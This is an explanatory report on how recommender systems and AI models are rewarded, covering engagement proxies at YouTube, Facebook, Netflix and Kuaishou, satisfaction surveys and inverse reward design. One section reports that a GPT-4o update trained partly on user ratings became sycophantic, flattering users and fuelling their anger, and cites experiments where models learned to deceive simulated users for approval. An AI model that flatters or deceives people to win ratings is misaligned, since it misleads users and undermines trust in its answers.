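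Even these small differences may not be real. The language model read captions, categories and transcripts, but didn't watch the videos. If it had too little text to judge a video, the researchers scored the video as 0, so a silent demonstration of how to mend a tap would count as no deeper than a dance. More than 11% of videos in the full dataset have no transcript, so a recommender that happened to show fewer of them would seem to favour depth. The results are more mixed in the smaller sample, where nearly all the videos have transcripts.

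The catalogue may also reflect earlier ranking, because it comes from a record of what people watched on a real platform, where the recommender had probably already chosen many of the videos. Creators had also had years to learn which videos do well. A random pick from the catalogue therefore doesn't show what people would see without ranking. Depth is a poor measure of sensationalism too, since the lowest level includes music and comedy as well as shock.

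### How much users choose for themselves

Some researchers think critics blame ranking for exposing people to content they would look for anyway. Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, although commentators had earlier warned that recommendations led people to such videos step by step. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite research finding that Facebook users' own choices did more than the ranking to limit their exposure to opposing views. In an experiment with automated Twitter accounts, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* found that the first accounts a bot followed strongly affected what it saw afterwards.

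In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) examined over 10 million posts on seven platforms. A user's posts linking to low-quality news sites got more engagement than the same user's posts linking to better ones. Comparing posts by the same user rules out the explanation that people who share low-quality news simply have more followers. It doesn't fully separate what users prefer from the effect of ranking, because a ranking algorithm that predicts a post will do well also shows it to more people.

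Ranking can also affect whom users follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia, users with the ranked feed engaged more and adopted more conservative policy priorities. The ranking showed them more posts by conservative activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Some began following the activists and kept following them after the ranking was switched off. An audit that used a chronological feed collected at that point would count the activists' posts as the user's own choice, even though the ranking had introduced them.

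This makes it hard to divide responsibility between users and ranking. If someone follows ten calm accounts and the ranking leads them to follow five angry ones, a third of the posts in their chronological feed will come from angry accounts, assuming all the accounts post equally often. An audit that starts after this will find that the ranking adds little, although one that started before would have found a large effect.

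### Experiments that changed the feed

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner Meta, tested chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on political attitudes, including how much people disliked the other side. This is strong evidence against the idea that a few months of ranking makes people much more hostile.

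These experiments provide less evidence about whether ranking promotes sensational content, because a feed can show people more outrage than they want without changing their opinions. The experiments also measured what happens when people stop using a ranked feed after years of use. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that turning ranking on changed people's views on current issues, while turning it off had little effect. An experiment that only turns ranking off could therefore miss a change that happened years ago. The researchers detected no effect on which party people supported.

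*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tried five new rankings. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and moved down insults and outrage. Others added reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

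Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, although the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Companies may therefore be able to reduce hostility without greatly reducing the time people spend on their platforms.

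However, participants who saw the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences with their feeds than the control group did, and their well-being didn't change. This seems at odds with the Twitter audit, in which people said they didn't want the angry political posts that the ranking chose. Perhaps participants in the experiment disliked what replaced such posts, since some of the new rankings inserted news or political content that nobody had asked for. The extension also worked only on computers, so participants who used their phones still saw the usual feeds there.

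A ranked feed does not always produce more engagement than a chronological one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that it reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but increased them in about a third of the simulated months. The result of an experiment lasting a few weeks could therefore depend on when it ran.

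### From text feeds to video

Most of this evidence comes from headlines and written posts, and not all of it applies equally well to video. The Upworthy trials are most relevant where people choose a video by its title and thumbnail, as in YouTube's search results. In a feed that plays each video automatically, the opening seconds have to attract the viewer instead.

TikTok chooses nearly all the videos in its main feed, whether or not the viewer follows their creators, so users' choices about whom to follow explain less of what they see there than on Twitter. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with automated accounts that had watched either Democratic or Republican videos. Across more than 280,000 recommendations, they found systematic differences in how much partisan content the two kinds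 of account received. Experiments with automated accounts can show what a feed recommends but not whether people want it, and partisan videos aren't necessarily sensational.

Small changes may also have larger effects on video platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on a platform that shows the average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign changed the ranking of at most one recommendation in 400. Total use still rose by about 2% that week, and use at night by nearly 15%, partly because the recommender adapted to the change. If a slight push towards sensational videos worked the same way, the recommender could learn to promote them more without any further decision by the company.

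The biggest difference is what the platforms reward. Replying to an infuriating post on X after three seconds helps to promote it, whereas swiping away an infuriating video after three seconds counts against it under a completed-view reward. The Twitter audit's finding about anger may therefore not carry over to such a feed, at least for videos annoying enough to make people leave. A completed-view reward would favour outrage that viewers enjoy watching, shocking clips that last eight seconds, and videos like the frozen-lake clip.

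## What happened when companies changed the reward

Several companies have changed the reward in products that millions of people use. These cases show effects that simulations leave out, such as how creators respond. But they are harder to interpret than experiments, because companies often change several things at once and choose which results to publish.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

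Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. In 2011, engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks. Business Insider reports that views rose sharply, but users often moved on to another video instead of finishing long ones. In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced the end of this system and compared it to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flicked past it.

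In its 2021 account of its system, YouTube describes a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match and clicks on a promising thumbnail, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan keeps trying until a video shows the match itself. If this takes five clicks, a reward for clicks counts five successes, but it would count only one if the fan had found the footage on the first click.

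The new system relied mainly on time watched, though it still used clicks. In August 2012, YouTube said it wanted videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including what people watched next. It later made the same change to search results, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

The reported results conflict. YouTube said in 2012 that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising, and in 2021 it added that views had immediately fallen by 20%. But Softpedia, a technology news site, reported that both views and total viewing time had fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fell by 20% and time per view rose by that much, total viewing time would be about 7% lower. The figures may cover different periods, so they don't prove YouTube wrong. In both accounts, people clicked less and stayed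 longer with each video.

YouTube also heard from creators who were making their videos shorter to raise their retention rate, and others who were making them longer to collect more watch time. It told them that neither change would necessarily help, because it was rewarding longer sessions. YouTube didn't say how many creators did either. The creators who shortened their videos did what the worked example predicts under a reward for completion, just because they believed that retention counted.

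### YouTube asks viewers about their time

Watch time also includes time that people regret. In the 2021 account, the engineer admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most views have no survey response, so a model predicts the rating the viewer would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against some real responses that it keeps out of the training data.

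The weight of each signal varies between people. If someone shares even the videos they rate poorly, their shares count for less. Tubefilter (2021) reports that some people are satisfied after watching small parts of videos, so the system may rely on watch time for one viewer and on the proportion watched for another.

Viewers can be satisfied with a video that misleads them, such as YouTube's example of a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube handles these videos with a rule separate from its surveys. Trained evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful, a model extends their judgements to the whole site, and the recommender demotes videos that are rated poorly. YouTube began demoting this "borderline" content in 2019. It reports a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to.

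YouTube had already acted against sensational videos in 2015, after noticing tabloid-style material on people's home pages. It reports that demoting such videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. If so, a system designed to increase watch time had been recommending videos that reduced it, perhaps because they made people less likely to return. But YouTube doesn't describe the test, and it gives the figure while defending itself against the suggestion that such material is good for business.

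### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018, Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, explained that Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. The company now wanted to favour posts that would start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said research had found that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook.

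The company also had a commercial motive. Metz, reporting for CNN from internal documents, writes that users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article also based on internal documents, reports that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave points to different kinds of response.

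| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The total also depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook treated the extra effort of choosing an emoji as a sign that the post had a stronger emotional effect.

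People comment to argue as well as to keep in touch. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying got 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted them all as significant comments, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any adjustment for who was talking to whom. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

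By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as expected, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse. In January, Fortune (2018) had reported a 5% fall in time spent, but that was too soon to show the effect of an update that Mosseri expected to take months.

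Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

Most of this evidence doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from other changes in those years. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic, which gave it a reason to complain. Nieman Lab discussed 2019 data on divisive topics and "angry" reactions, but cautioned that such content might have risen even without the new ranking. A Facebook spokesman said some political divisions had been growing for decades.

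Tests that changed only one part of the reward provide better evidence. Facebook had scored a post higher if it predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share the post. In early tests, reducing this bonus for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

Staff then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced MSI, the proxy that the change was meant to repair. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

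### OpenAI adds users' ratings

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

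OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have 20% of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though it still scores lower on the main signal.

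OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in the test whether or not it had improved. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

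The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned to deceive simulated users for a thumbs-up, make the ratings a plausible cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a test of the same update without the ratings.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems that testers notice but can't measure well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company will weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which it will also have to measure by proxy.

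### Predicting the answers that viewers didn't give

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how to put survey answers into a recommender's reward. The researchers work at Google and tested their method on a large platform that they don't name.

They first analysed more than two million interactions in which users had rated their satisfaction from one to five. Ratings were higher on average when users had completed more of an item, but users who had finished the same proportion often gave very different ratings.

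Only about 2% of people answered a survey when they received one, and the platform recorded thousands of other signals for every answer. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. Train a model on the answers to predict the chance that a particular user would give a particular item four or five stars. Most answers are favourable, so the model could score well by predicting that everyone is happy. To prevent this, unfavourable answers count three to five times as much in training.
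2. Multiply the reward for engagement by the predicted chance. If the chance is below 0.75, set the reward to zero.
3. Train the policy on the new reward with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes each recorded choice more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Begin with engagement alone until the predictions are reasonably good.

The table applies the second step to the four videos in the worked example, with watch time as the engagement reward. The chances of a high rating are assumptions.

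| Video | Expected watch time | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Watch time × chance | With the 0.75 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, joke | 9.5 s | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0 |
| B, explainer | 45.1 s | 0.8 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| C, sensational clip | 54.9 s | 0.2 | 11.0 | 0 |
| D, documentary | 349 s | 0.9 | 314 | 314 |

The explainer now ranks above the sensational clip, which no correction for video length could achieve. Without the cut-off, the clip would still earn a higher reward than the joke.

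In a live test that lasted over a month, Christakopoulou and colleagues changed the reward of one of the systems that propose items for the platform's final ranking.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Engagement predicted to be satisfying | +0.23% |
| Engagement predicted to be unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
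| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed items | −3.03% |

The first two rows are the main result, but they depend on a second model's predictions of satisfaction because there were too few real answers. The last three rows are a more independent check, since the researchers hadn't used likes, dislikes or dismissals to train the satisfaction predictor. Multiplying by the predicted chance without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

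### Surveys on Facebook Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar approach on Facebook Reels, the company's short-video feed. Meta asks randomly chosen users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, and trains a small model on the answers. This model takes the main ranking system's predictions as inputs, so it can learn, for example, how strongly a predicted like indicates real interest. Meta has also found that some people like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content.

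Before the surveys, Meta used rules of thumb to identify people's interests. According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that these rules identified as matching a user's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it identifies are still wrong. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%.

In Meta's live tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The engagement gain is surprisingly large compared with the 0.1% gain in watch time that is typical at Kuaishou, but Meta doesn't define "total user engagement", and it may be quite different from watch time.

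Meta uses survey predictions alongside engagement to rank videos. The predictions give a "modest boost" to videos with high predicted interest and move others down. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, an undated description of Facebook's Video tab, says the system orders videos by how likely people are to engage with them. X's 2026 code, described earlier, also scores predicted actions such as replies and dwell time.

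### Who answers and what the question asks

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people receive a survey about a video that half of them liked. If 3% of the people who liked it answer, but only 1% of the others do, the company gets 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones. The video then appears to satisfy 75% of its viewers instead of 50%. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why most of the answers they collected were favourable.

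Companies can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that respond less often. For example, if young people answer half as often as older people, each young person's answer can count twice. But this works only for differences the company has recorded. In the invented example, if the two groups are the same age and use the app equally often, weighting leaves the estimate at 75%. *USM* (2024) is named after another method meant to deal with biased surveys, *Unbiased Survey Modeling*.

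Surveying users more often isn't an easy solution. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with a news recommendation project's weekly surveys, even though the researchers had tried to keep them short. Individual answers are also unreliable. According to research summarised in *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and their ratings move towards any predicted rating they can see.

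*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) concludes from earlier research that surveys represent satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does. This is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers usually measure satisfaction with surveys. An independent test needs another outcome that survey answers should predict.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, used return visits as that outcome. The researchers, who work at Meta, put three questions about recommended videos to separate samples of users in 18 countries. They then tested whether the answers helped predict who would return to watch videos the next day. The prediction model already used records of what each person had done over the previous 28 days.

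| Survey question added to the model | Answers | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

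Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Unsurprisingly, people who say they will come back do so more often, and some of them may have been thinking about the app in general rather than the video.

The second question was whether a video was worth someone's time, which is closest to what a service would want to know if it hoped people would be glad they had watched. Yet the answers didn't improve the prediction. They may have repeated information already in the behavioural records, or people may return to an app for videos they don't consider worth their time. A company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits may end up measuring habit along with satisfaction.

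Answers to the first two questions had a correlation of 0.63 when the researchers compared average answers for similar types of video, so the questions overlap considerably. The paper's confidence interval for this correlation, 0.71 to 0.75, excludes 0.63, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Bakhshi and colleagues then added predicted answers to the first question to the platform's ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36 points and "not interested" responses by 2.6. The effect on return visits was tiny and only just distinguishable from zero, but the drop in bad reactions was much clearer. Meta also says that the interest surveys on Reels improved retention, although answers to that question hadn't helped to predict who would return. Both can be true, because a ranking can improve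 the app for everyone even if one person's answer is a poor predictor of whether they will return the next day.

### Return visits and Netflix's proxy rewards

A company that cares about return visits could reward them directly. The Kuaishou system described earlier does this by trying to shorten the time between sessions. Netflix considered a similar approach for subscriptions, since satisfied members should in principle stay. But Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, conclude that optimising for retention alone is impractical. One difficulty is that a monthly renewal is a single yes or no covering every recommendation in that month, so it contains little information about any particular one.

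Netflix instead rewards a combination of responses to each recommendation, which might include whether a member plays a series, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. Finishing a series can mean choosing to return to it for weeks, so it is much stronger evidence of interest than finishing a ten-second comedy clip. Netflix's engineers warn that maximising the share of recommendations that people play can promote clickbait.

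Responses such as finishing a series or giving it a thumbs-up often arrive late or not at all. If Netflix waited weeks to see who finished a series, its recommender would be slow to adapt, especially to new releases. It therefore predicts the missing responses from what a member has done so far. If someone has watched three episodes in two days, the system might estimate a 70% chance that they will finish, and update that estimate later. The designers can then write a simple reward for finishing and thumbs-up ratings, and use the prediction model to work out how early viewing relates to them.

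To refine the reward, engineers repeatedly propose a sign of long-term satisfaction, define a reward that includes it, train a new policy and run an A/B test. Pan and colleagues at Netflix don't publish figures from these tests, but they describe a common failure. A model that predicts the proxy reward more accurately on recorded data often leaves measures of long-term satisfaction flat, or even lowers them, in a live test. They attribute this to a mismatch between the proxy and long-term satisfaction, so they adjust the reward and keep the more accurate model.

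This is useful evidence that a stronger optimiser can show that a reward is bad in a real product, as it did in the simulated traffic experiments. However, Netflix also judges success by measures it chose. A member may keep a subscription because a favourite series returns next year, or because they forgot to cancel.

### Limits instead of weights

Most of these changes add a signal to the reward or change the weight of an existing one. In a weighted sum, a gain in one signal can make up for a loss in another. Suppose one feed produces 60 minutes of viewing and two shares per user, and another produces 50 minutes and four shares. If each share counts as three minutes, the first feed scores 66 and the second scores 62. If the company instead maximised viewing time among feeds with at least three shares per user, it would choose the second feed however long people watched the first.

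Cai and colleagues build such limits into their Kuaishou system in two stages. They first train a separate policy to get each of the other responses, such as shares or downloads. They then train a final policy to maximise watch time, with a penalty for moving away from the earlier policies. If the final policy moves too far from the choices that lead people to share videos, the penalty outweighs the gain in watch time.

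The method works like the penalties described earlier that keep a policy close to a trusted one, but here the reference policies come from optimising other proxies. They can protect sharing and downloading, but not anything that Kuaishou doesn't record. A shocking clip that people watch to the end and share with friends would satisfy both parts of the system. A company could limit low survey ratings in the same way if it could predict them well enough.

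### Treating the reward as evidence

All these companies wrote a new reward after noticing a fault in the old one. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), proposes that a system should allow for such faults from the start. The system treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about their goal, and remains uncertain about what the goal is. In outline:

P(goal given the written reward) ∝ P(designers write this reward if they have this goal) × P(goal)

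The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor on the right is how likely the goal seemed before anyone wrote the reward.

Suppose designers develop a recommender on a catalogue of lessons, where people who finish a video also learn from it, and they choose to reward completed views. They might want people to finish videos, or they might want people to learn. In that catalogue, the reward serves both goals equally well, so a system that initially assigned the goals equal probability would still do so after taking the designers' choice of reward into account.

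Then someone uploads the frozen-lake clip, which 84% of viewers finish but which teaches them nothing. About 55% of viewers finish the explainer and learn from it. The clip is worth 0.84 if the goal is finishing and 0 if the goal is learning, an average of 0.42. The explainer is worth 0.55 under either goal, so the system shows the explainer. A recommender that took the written reward literally would show the clip.

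In the accounts described here, no company mentions using this method in a feed. Christakopoulou and colleagues cite the 2017 paper only for the point that an incomplete reward leads to unexpected behaviour. To use the method, a company would need a list of possible goals and a model of how its engineers choose rewards. It would also need to estimate how much each video serves each goal, including goals that viewing records don't measure, such as learning.
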